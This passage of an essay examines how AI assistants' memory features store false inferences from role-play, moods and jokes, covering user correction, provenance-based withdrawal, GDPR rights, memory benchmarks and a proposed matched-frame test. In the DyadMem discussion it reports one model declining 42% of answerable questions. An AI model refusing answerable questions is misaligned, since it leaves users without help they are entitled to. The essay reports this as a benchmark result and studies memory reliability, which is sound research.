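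Participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Judging from the study's figures, they were uncomfortable with about two thirds of the inaccurate inferences but only 9% of the accurate ones. They reacted worst to inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, for which average comfort was 1.7.

Several of the errors came from text that the participants had never meant as a description of themselves. The program treated a detail in a pasted job description as true of the person applying for the job. It inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course. It also generalised a single request into a habit. The participant who had made that request wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time", and objected to a system that treats something mentioned once as a "large core memory".

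Monteiro and colleagues conclude that users should be able to correct or retract an inference a system has already made, restrict who can use it, or let it expire. Colm would want to retract the false divorce and let the 1 a.m. message expire. He might be happy for the assistant to know about his allergy but not for advertisers to know. Participants rated their comfort at 3.8 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it and 2.3 when outside tools acted on it. They were more protective of inferences about relationships, such as a divorce, than of those about interests.

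The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' program, so the 77% does not measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's memory. But other users probably need to see the evidence too. Participants used the links to source messages to work out whether an inference was made up or based on a misreading of why they had typed a message, and then to decide what to do about it.

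### Withdrawing a role-play and everything inferred from it

Those links could also let a user undo the effects of a whole conversation at once. Colm would mark the smuggler scene as fiction, and the system would remove "is divorced" together with anything it had inferred from the divorce. Anthropic already offers something similar by subject, since Claude deletes all its sensitive entries when a user turns sensitive topics off. Withdrawal by source would need a record of provenance, and it could work like this:

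1. Whenever the system writes an entry, it records the messages and earlier entries that support it.
2. Colm marks the scene as fiction, and the system stops treating its lines as evidence about his life.
3. The system rechecks every entry that relied on those lines, then every entry that relied on an entry it has just removed, until nothing else changes.

An entry may have several independent sets of support, J₁, J₂ and so on. The rule is

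keep the entry if at least one set Jᵢ contains nothing withdrawn

Programs called truth maintenance systems have used this idea since the 1970s. Applied to Colm, it would give these results:

| Entry | Sets of support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is divorced | {line in the scene} | Remove |
| Lives alone | {"is divorced"} | Remove |
| Cooks for one | {"is divorced", curry request} | Remove, because it needs both |
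| Likes crime novels | {line in the scene}, {request for novels in May} | Keep |
| Is allergic to peanuts | {restaurant request} | Keep |

The entry "Enjoys acting out crime stories" is based on Colm having played the scene, not on anything the smuggler said, so it should stay when he marks the scene as fiction. If he asks the assistant to forget the scene altogether, the assistant should delete the entry too. A good control would let him choose between marking the scene as fiction and forgetting it.

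It is difficult to record accurately which entries each memory was based on. A model that reads the whole store before writing each entry would have read "is divorced" before writing every later one. If the system counted all of those entries as dependent on the divorce, withdrawing "is divorced" could delete months of good memories. If it recorded only the entries that the model listed as support, it might miss that "cooks for one" came partly from the divorce.

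The system could avoid this problem by rebuilding the profile from Colm's messages, leaving out the scene. That takes more computing, but ChatGPT's background process already goes back over old conversations. The rebuilt profile might still contain traces of the false entry, because some of Colm's later messages were replies to answers that the entry had shaped.

Provenance links also reduce privacy, because they preserve information about old chats. If Colm deletes a chat, the system should not secretly keep its text to explain an entry. It could keep an anonymous label that connects the entries from that chat, or ask him when he deletes the chat whether to delete those entries too. Asking would fix the problem in Claude, which currently keeps entries after the chat they came from is deleted.

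### What European law adds

People whom the GDPR protects have legal rights in addition to the settings an assistant offers. Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, any data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own.

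The duty to keep data accurate applies even if nobody complains, but users can exercise the right to correction only if they know something is wrong. The separate right to a copy of their data, which the audit by Dash and colleagues relied on, can help them find errors, but few people will search thousands of exported messages for one false sentence.

Both articles apply to inferences. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and in the 2017 *Nowak* case the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. Under European regulators' guidance on profiling, the right to correction covers the finished profile as well as the data used to build it. "Is divorced" is therefore Colm's personal data even though he never sincerely said it.

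What counts as inaccurate is less clear. The court added in *Nowak* that candidates can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam, because the script accurately shows what they wrote. By the same reasoning, the smuggler chat accurately records a game, and the entry "said in March, after an outage, that he was done with engineering" accurately records what he said on a bad night, but the entry "is divorced" is false.

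The entry "Wants to leave engineering" is harder to judge. A company could defend it as a fair reading of Colm's own words, and if the entry said "14% likely", the company could argue that the estimate was sound. Colm's best remedy might then be to add a statement under Article 16, such as "written at 1 a.m. after an outage", which would also give the model the context the original entry lacked.

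Google tells Gemini users that privacy laws such as the GDPR may give them the right to have inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses corrected. They can send a request through the help centre, report a legal issue below a response or, if eligible, edit the memory summary. Because Google officially limits the summary to the United States, Europeans may have this right but not the easiest way to use it. Google relies on consent for Memory under EU and UK law, so users can withdraw it at any time, but that is a drastic way to fix one entry.

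### Who should do the checking?

A strong argument for user control is that only Colm can say with certainty whether he was joking. A company that refused to let him correct his profile would be claiming to know him better than he does. But assistants create nearly all memory entries without the user asking, so relying on users to correct them means asking people to audit a record they didn't write and may not know about.

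Asking users to approve every new entry would not solve this. Dash and colleagues found roughly one new entry for every eleven user messages, so someone who sends 30 messages a day would get about 1,000 requests a year and would probably start approving them unread. Monteiro and colleagues would like users to accept or reject each new inference before the assistant uses it, but they also warn that reviewing everything takes effort and constant permission requests can become an unreasonable burden.

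The assistant could instead show only the entries most worth checking. The program in their study put the most sensitive inferences first, but a sensitive entry can be obviously correct. It would be better to rank entries by the chance that each is false multiplied by the harm it would do if it were. With Colm's invented numbers from earlier, "opposes universal suffrage" scores 16.6, "is divorced" about 5, "is a physicist" and "wants to leave engineering" about 3 each, and the peanut allergy only 0.3. He could check the political label first and ignore the allergy entry, which is correct.

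This ranking would fail where the system was confidently wrong. If it had mistaken the smuggler's line for a real confession, it would rate the divorce as unlikely to be false and put it near the bottom. The list should include a few entries chosen at random and show the message each one came from. Colm would recognize the mistake as soon as he read "I lost the house in the divorce, so now I run cigarettes."

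## How to test whether an assistant weighs signals well

Colm can check only his own profile. To find out how well an assistant handles jokes, moods and role-play in general, a tester needs many users and must know the truth about each. The test must penalise false entries as well as missing ones.

### Why recall alone rewards storing everything

The simplest memory test gives an assistant some facts about a user and asks about them later. Let T be the true, lasting facts that the user revealed, and S the entries that the system stored. Then

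recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|

where S ∩ T is the set of stored entries that are also true and lasting, and the bars count the items in a set. An extra entry can raise recall or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it. A system that stored all five of Colm's messages literally would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 20%, because only the allergy belongs in memory. A tester who asked only what Colm can't eat would give it full marks.

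In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 50 simulated users 31 hidden facts each and had every user work through 31 tasks with an assistant. Each task gave one fact a chance to come up without naming it. Another model then tried to reconstruct the facts from what the assistant had stored. Assistants completed 99.9% of the tasks even without memory, so task completion reveals almost nothing about what a system remembers.

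| Memory system | Score from the whole store | Score from the five entries it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, word for word | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| A-Mem, which writes linked notes | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Scores run from 0 to 1. The system that kept every message came first, narrowly, on the whole store. A-Mem came first when the systems had to find the right entries themselves, so clutter does make retrieval worse. But an untrue entry such as "Is divorced" would lower the result only if it pushed a useful entry out of the top five.

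MemAudit also shows how hard it is to keep a good record of a mood. Working from the whole store, these three systems scored 0.76 to 0.77 for how users like an assistant to help them, but only 0.42 to 0.45 for one-off past events. Ma and colleagues explain that systems often keep the event but lose its context or consequence. "Said in March, after an outage, that he was done with engineering" is a record of this kind, because it looks like a career plan if the outage is left out.

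### Scoring each stage separately

A final answer can be right or wrong for many reasons, so Tao and colleagues score the stages of memory one by one in DyadMem. The benchmark has 3,065 long histories, and people checked the list of entries that a good system should add or delete after each conversation. These are the averages for 16 open-weight and 4 proprietary models:

| What DyadMem measures | Open-weight | Proprietary |
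|---|---|---|
| Stored entries that match the list (precision) | 54% | 61% |
| Entries on the list that the model stored (recall) | 15% | 18% |
| Deletions that were wrong | 84% | 78% |
| Right answers when given the correct memories | 91% | 91% |
| Right answers from the model's own memories | 48% | 57% |

The first two rows measure false and missed writes only approximately, because an entry that matches nothing on the list may be true but too trivial to include.

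The deletion figures suggest that cleaning up later is a risky way to fix false writes. Even when the models had a correct store and the latest conversation, about four in five of their deletions were wrong. A system with that error rate could delete the record of Colm's allergy while clearing out old moods.

DyadMem also shows how a final score can mislead. Kimi K3 scored highest when answering from its own memories, with 75% right, although it had stored only 19% of the entries on the list. About 8% of its right answers had no support in the memories it retrieved. For the small model Qwen3 4B, that share was 27%, so a right answer can easily be a lucky guess.

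On DyadMem, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model at capturing entries but answered only 42% of questions correctly, largely because it declined to answer another 42%. Every question has an answer, so declining always loses marks. But if Colm mentioned a divorce only while role-playing a smuggler, declining to say whether he is divorced would be the right response.

DyadMem tells its annotators not to take jokes and venting literally, but its main results don't score such messages separately. The conversations also probably contain few false claims, because a language model wrote them under instructions to keep each user's job, family and city consistent. About 15% of turns are off-topic chat, which must not reveal the user's habits or identity. Colm's claims to be a physicist and to be divorced would both break these rules.

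PERMA, another benchmark of personalised memory, adds erratic user behaviour to some conversations as noise. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, ran nine methods on it. In their results, noise lowered average accuracy from 53.0% to 52.7% on single-domain tasks and from 48.3% to 46.6% on cross-domain tasks, where two methods lost about 5 points. Erratic behaviour is a different problem from insincerity, though, because someone can type chaotically and mean every word, and a tidy message such as "I'm a physicist, so skip the basics" can be insincere.

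### Temporary interests and real changes

Three benchmarks come closer to the problem of passing moods, because what their users want changes over time.

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymised social media events. They gave each candidate preference one point for an explicit sign of support, such as a like, and half a point for an implicit one, such as a long look. A lasting preference needed at least 20 points from explicit signs or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term interest needed only 3.

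One test checks whether an assistant still relies on a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it has expired. GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of cases when it used notes it had written about the user, and in 51% when it used Mem0. Coding agents that searched the raw history did so in 37% to 40% of cases. They could find the evidence but often treated it as current.

These results apply only loosely to moods. Each history covers 30 days, so an obsession that lasted a month would look like an enduring interest. The interests were also real while they lasted. The benchmark includes chats with AI companions, but in those chats the AI plays the character and the users write as themselves.

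In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash swap the notes they had written about users. Both models were better at leaving out unwanted personal details when they used GPT-5.5's notes. Test designers can use swaps like this to help tell whether a bad answer comes from the notes or from how the answering model used them.

HorizonBench tests whether a model can detect that a life event has changed what a user wants. Each of its 4,245 questions offers five replies, and when a preference has changed, one reply usually fits the old preference. The best model in the main comparison answered 53% correctly. When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating the change, accuracy on a sample of the changed-preference questions rose by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models had trouble inferring the change from the event, even when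 given all the relevant conversations.

A system could do well on HorizonBench's questions about changed preferences by assuming too readily that people change. About 41% of the benchmark's questions concern preferences that stayed the same, which limits this strategy, but the results do not separate out cases in which a bad night only made a change look likely. Collaborative storytelling makes up 26% of the conversations, a share chosen to match how people use chatbots. These conversations would be good for checking whether a model mistakes a story for the user's life, but the questions test only whether the model can pick the reply that suits the user's current preferences.

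The third benchmark, *FINPERMA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tests assistants that advise simulated investors. Each wrong option in a multiple-choice question is labelled with the mistake that would lead to it. One label is "single-signal over-inference", which means drawing too much from one piece of evidence. This was the second most common mistake, after answering as if the assistant knew nothing about the investor and ahead of getting the timing wrong. Together the three made up about 66% of errors, so over-inference from one signal accounted for at most about a third. GPT-5.6 Sol was especially prone to this mistake.

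FinPerMA also contains questions asked right after a shock such as a market crash, and an assistant scores better on these if it has already revised its view of the investor's preferences. Fixed rules determine how those preferences change, so within the benchmark the change is real. But a real investor might be frightened for a week and then feel as before. Colm's 1 a.m. message also follows a shock, so a developer who tuned an assistant on these questions might teach it to believe him.

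### True preferences in the wrong place

Even a correct entry can make an answer worse. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models user profiles that included preferences such as a humorous tone, then had them write formal messages. One model explained a user's rental history to a tenant-screening company in the style of a comedian. All the models could recall every preference perfectly, but they applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out.

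Mistral 7B had the lowest of those figures, but it also applied only half of the preferences that suited the message. A test of restraint alone would have ranked it first, just as a test of recall alone favours a system that stores everything. GPT-5.2 was more selective, applying 41% of unsuitable preferences and 87% of suitable ones. Instructing Gemini 3 Pro to use only suitable preferences reduced its use of unsuitable ones from 86% to 13%, while its use of suitable ones fell only from 89% to 85%.

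Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, use a neater design. They pair two situations with the same preference and the same request, and following the preference makes sense in only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version there is plenty of credit on the user's wristband, and in the other there is only enough for coffee from an urn. Their main score is

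Δ = use of the preference where it fits − use where it does not

A model that always uses the preference scores zero, and so does one that never uses it.

Eight recent models handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs when they chose from four ready-made replies, but in only 4% to 18% when they wrote their own answers. In 71% to 92% of pairs, their written answers used the preference in both situations. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. The two scores follow slightly different rules, but the gap is large enough to suggest that multiple-choice tests make models look more selective than they are.

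### A matched-frame test

None of the results above shows how often a system stores a claim that the user typed but did not mean. MirageBench, OP-Bench, RPEval, PersistBench and OpenAI's internal tests don't show this either, because they mostly start with true information about invented users. Testers could measure it by applying PairPref's method to the write stage, keeping the user's words the same and changing the reason for typing them. The design below is a proposal that nobody has run.

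The tester starts with one sentence and places it in five settings, or *frames*. "I'm done with engineering" works in all of them:

| Frame | What surrounds the sentence | What the system may store |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere statement | Colm has handed in his notice and wants help applying to train as a teacher | Is leaving engineering |
| Mood | It is 1 a.m., and he wants help with a report on an outage | A dated record of what he said |
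| Role-play | He has set up a scene in which he plays an engineer who runs away to sea | Enjoys acting out stories |
| Test | He asks for career advice, then repeats the question as someone who would never leave engineering | Nothing about his career plans |
| Provocation | He tells the assistant that AI has made engineers pointless, to see how it reacts | Nothing about his career plans |

Before the test starts, the tester writes down the truth about each simulated user. Colm is leaving engineering in the first frame and staying in the other four. Each case then runs as follows:

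1. A new account holds a few ordinary conversations that establish who the user is.
2. The user types the sentence in one of the five frames. The same conversation also includes an unrelated true fact, such as a peanut allergy.
3. Ten neutral conversations follow, on subjects such as recipes and databases. Some real time must pass between them, because systems such as ChatGPT's revise their memory in the background.
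4. The tester reads everything in the store that the product makes visible.
5. In a new conversation, the user asks something that the claim might affect, such as which conferences to attend next year. Only afterwards does the user ask directly, "What do you know about my work?"
6. If the assistant has stored or used a false claim, the user corrects it. After more neutral conversations, the tester repeats steps 4 and 5.

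The tester has to ask the indirect question first because a direct one might prompt the assistant to look up the claim or write a new memory entry. The tester also needs a control in which the user never types the sentence, since an assistant might suggest a career change to anyone.

The allergy in step 2 prevents a system from getting a perfect result in the role-play frame by ignoring every conversation that looks like fiction. Such a system would miss a write each time.

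Some mood cases should end differently, with Colm resigning a month later. A good system would wait after the first message and update its memory once he resigns. Without such cases, the test would reward systems that never believe anyone who is upset.

### Four measures

The *false-write rate*, F, is the share of mood, role-play, test and provocation cases in which the system stores the claim as a lasting fact. Testers should report it separately for each kind of case, because a system might handle role-play well and moods badly. Storing "said in March, after an outage, that he was done with engineering" does not count as a false write, but storing "wants to leave engineering" does.

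The *missed-write rate*, M, is the share of sincere claims that the system fails to store. Testers should count the allergies separately.

One number can combine the two rates:

D = 1 − F − M

If a system stores the sentence 85% of the time, whatever the frame, its false-write rate is 85%, its missed-write rate is 15%, and D is zero. D is also zero for a system that stores everything or nothing. Only a system that responds to the frame can score above zero, and a perfect one scores 1. However, D weights both errors equally, so it can't replace separate results for subjects such as health and politics.

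The *effect on later answers* is the share of answers to the indirect question that rely on the claim, minus the same share in the control condition. If 12% of answers after a role-play assume that Colm is changing career, compared with 4% in the control condition, the effect is 8 percentage points. This measure is essential when testers can see only part of a product's memory store. An answer that covers both possibilities, such as "if you're still planning to leave engineering", needs its own category. Lu and colleagues excluded such answers, but here they would show that the assistant remembered the claim and was unsure of it.

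The *survival of a correction* is the share of corrected claims that stay out of both the memory store and the assistant's answers for a set number of later conversations. The original chat should remain in the user's history during this period, so the test can show whether a background process rereads the smuggler scene and recreates the entry.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose one assistant makes false writes in 10% of role-play cases and another in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

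n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases for each assistant, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.10 and 0.15, this gives just over 680, and a slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 685 is a reasonable target. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% takes only about 200 cases, but between 10% and 12% it takes more than 3,800.

Testing one assistant on 685 cases in each of six conditions, five frames and a control, requires 4,110 accounts. Each account holds at least eleven conversations, so the test needs more than 45,000 conversations before the tester asks any questions about memory. Software can produce that many, but few researchers could do it by hand. A paired analysis may need fewer cases, because the same claims appear in every condition.

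The cases must also be independent. If a tester writes 20 claims and rewords each one about 34 times, the total is close to 685, but a system that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand others. With m versions of each claim and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of cases is worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 would reduce 685 cases to the equivalent of about 160. PairPref has a similar structure, with 1,227 pairs built around 45 preferences, and Lu and colleagues allow for it when they calculate their margins of error. For a matched-frame test, it would be better to write hundreds of different claims than to reword a few.

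Role-play cases produce too few wrong entries to test corrections precisely. If the assistant wrongly stores something in 10% of 685 cases, the tester has only about 69 entries to correct, and an estimate based on those could be off by 12 percentage points either way. The tester could create more by having other simulated users state something plainly, wait until the system stores it, and then correct it.

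### Simulated users and model judges

Simulated users make such a test possible. Ma and colleagues argue that a researcher can decide in advance what is true of these users, control what they reveal, and create as many as needed without invading anyone's privacy. Li and colleagues point out that a history of real conversations could fit several different sequences of preferences, so there may be no way to establish the right answer.

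But simulated people may be much easier to read than real ones. A language model writing a role-play will probably mark the scene clearly and stay in it, whereas Colm might drift into character halfway through a question about trains. A system could therefore do well in the test and badly in real use. Wang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that accuracy on FinPerMA does not establish how well an assistant would serve real investors.

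Simulated users also don't always do what the design requires. Ma and colleagues had reviewers check 30 cases that a model had classified as memory failures, and the reviewers confirmed that the user had revealed the relevant fact in only 22. A matched-frame test would need the same check for each frame. If readers who see the whole conversation can't tell that Colm is playing a part, the script has failed, and the result should not count against the memory system.

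Researchers also use language models to mark the results, and these models make mistakes. In DyadMem, GPT-5 mini agreed with human markers on 87% of answers. It rejected 18% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 11% of those that people rejected. BenchPreS's model judge agreed with people 89% of the time.

Errors of that size matter when the rate being measured is low. If a judge is wrong in a share e of cases, in both directions, it will report

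measured rate = F(1 − e) + (1 − F)e

If the judge's error rate, e, is 11%, an actual false-write rate of 10% would be measured as 19%, and one of 15% as 23%. The gap between the two assistants would shrink, and the tester would need about 1,700 cases per condition instead of 685. If people check a large enough sample to estimate e, the tester can use it to correct the measured rates. Judge errors affect rankings less than rates. When Tao and colleagues compared three judges, no model moved by more than three places.

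A matched-frame test can make the judge's job easier because the tester already knows whether Colm was joking. The judge only needs to decide whether a stored entry means the same thing as the sentence "Colm wants to leave engineering".

### Who decides what a message meant?

Benchmarks that test restraint have clear answers partly because they leave out difficult cases. Yoon and colleagues removed situations in which people from different backgrounds might disagree about whether a preference was suitable. In PairPref, two annotators agreed on 99% of judgements in a sample of 200 pairs, after the researchers revised the situations. Models' scores on these benchmarks therefore show how they handle clear cases, and ambiguous ones are probably harder.

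People agree less when they have to infer a change in someone's preferences. Li and colleagues showed three annotators a user's old preference and the conversation about a life event. In 13% of 60 cases, most annotators did not choose the new preference that the benchmark treats as correct. Provocation is likely to divide readers even more, as the hardest playful comments did in Hong and colleagues' study.

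A tester should keep the disputed cases and score them separately. For each one, several readers could estimate how likely it is that the user meant the words. When the readers disagree, the assistant should gain marks for storing nothing or asking the user, and lose marks for confidently recording that the user did or did not mean them.

Only real users can say what they meant, so the test also needs volunteers who label their own messages. They could export their chat history, as the 80 participants in the audit by Dash and colleagues did, and answer three questions about each message in a sample:

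- Did you mean this literally when you typed it?
- Is it still true?
- Would you want an assistant to remember it?

They should answer before seeing what the assistant stored, because a false entry such as "is divorced" might influence how they remember the conversation. The first question works best within a few days, while people still know why they typed something. The second needs repeating a month or two later, because even Colm might not have known on the night of the outage whether he would still want to leave.

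Participants who label their own messages may call a cruel remark a joke because they regret it. People with the most embarrassing histories are probably the least likely to volunteer, and their conversations may include the messages that systems handle worst. Chats also contain details about relatives and colleagues who haven't agreed to take part. To protect their privacy, participants could label the chats on their own computers and send the researchers only the labels and counts.

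Volunteers would also have to label a lot of messages. If 3% of messages contained a role-play claim, they would need to label almost 23,000 to find 685 claims. That is about as many user messages as there were in the conversations Dash and colleagues analysed, and several claims from one person would not be independent. A smaller study could still show whether the simulated results are realistic. With the volunteers' permission, researchers could also change the names and details in the labelled messages and use them as scripts for the matched-frame test, so that at least some of its jokes would come from people who were really joking.
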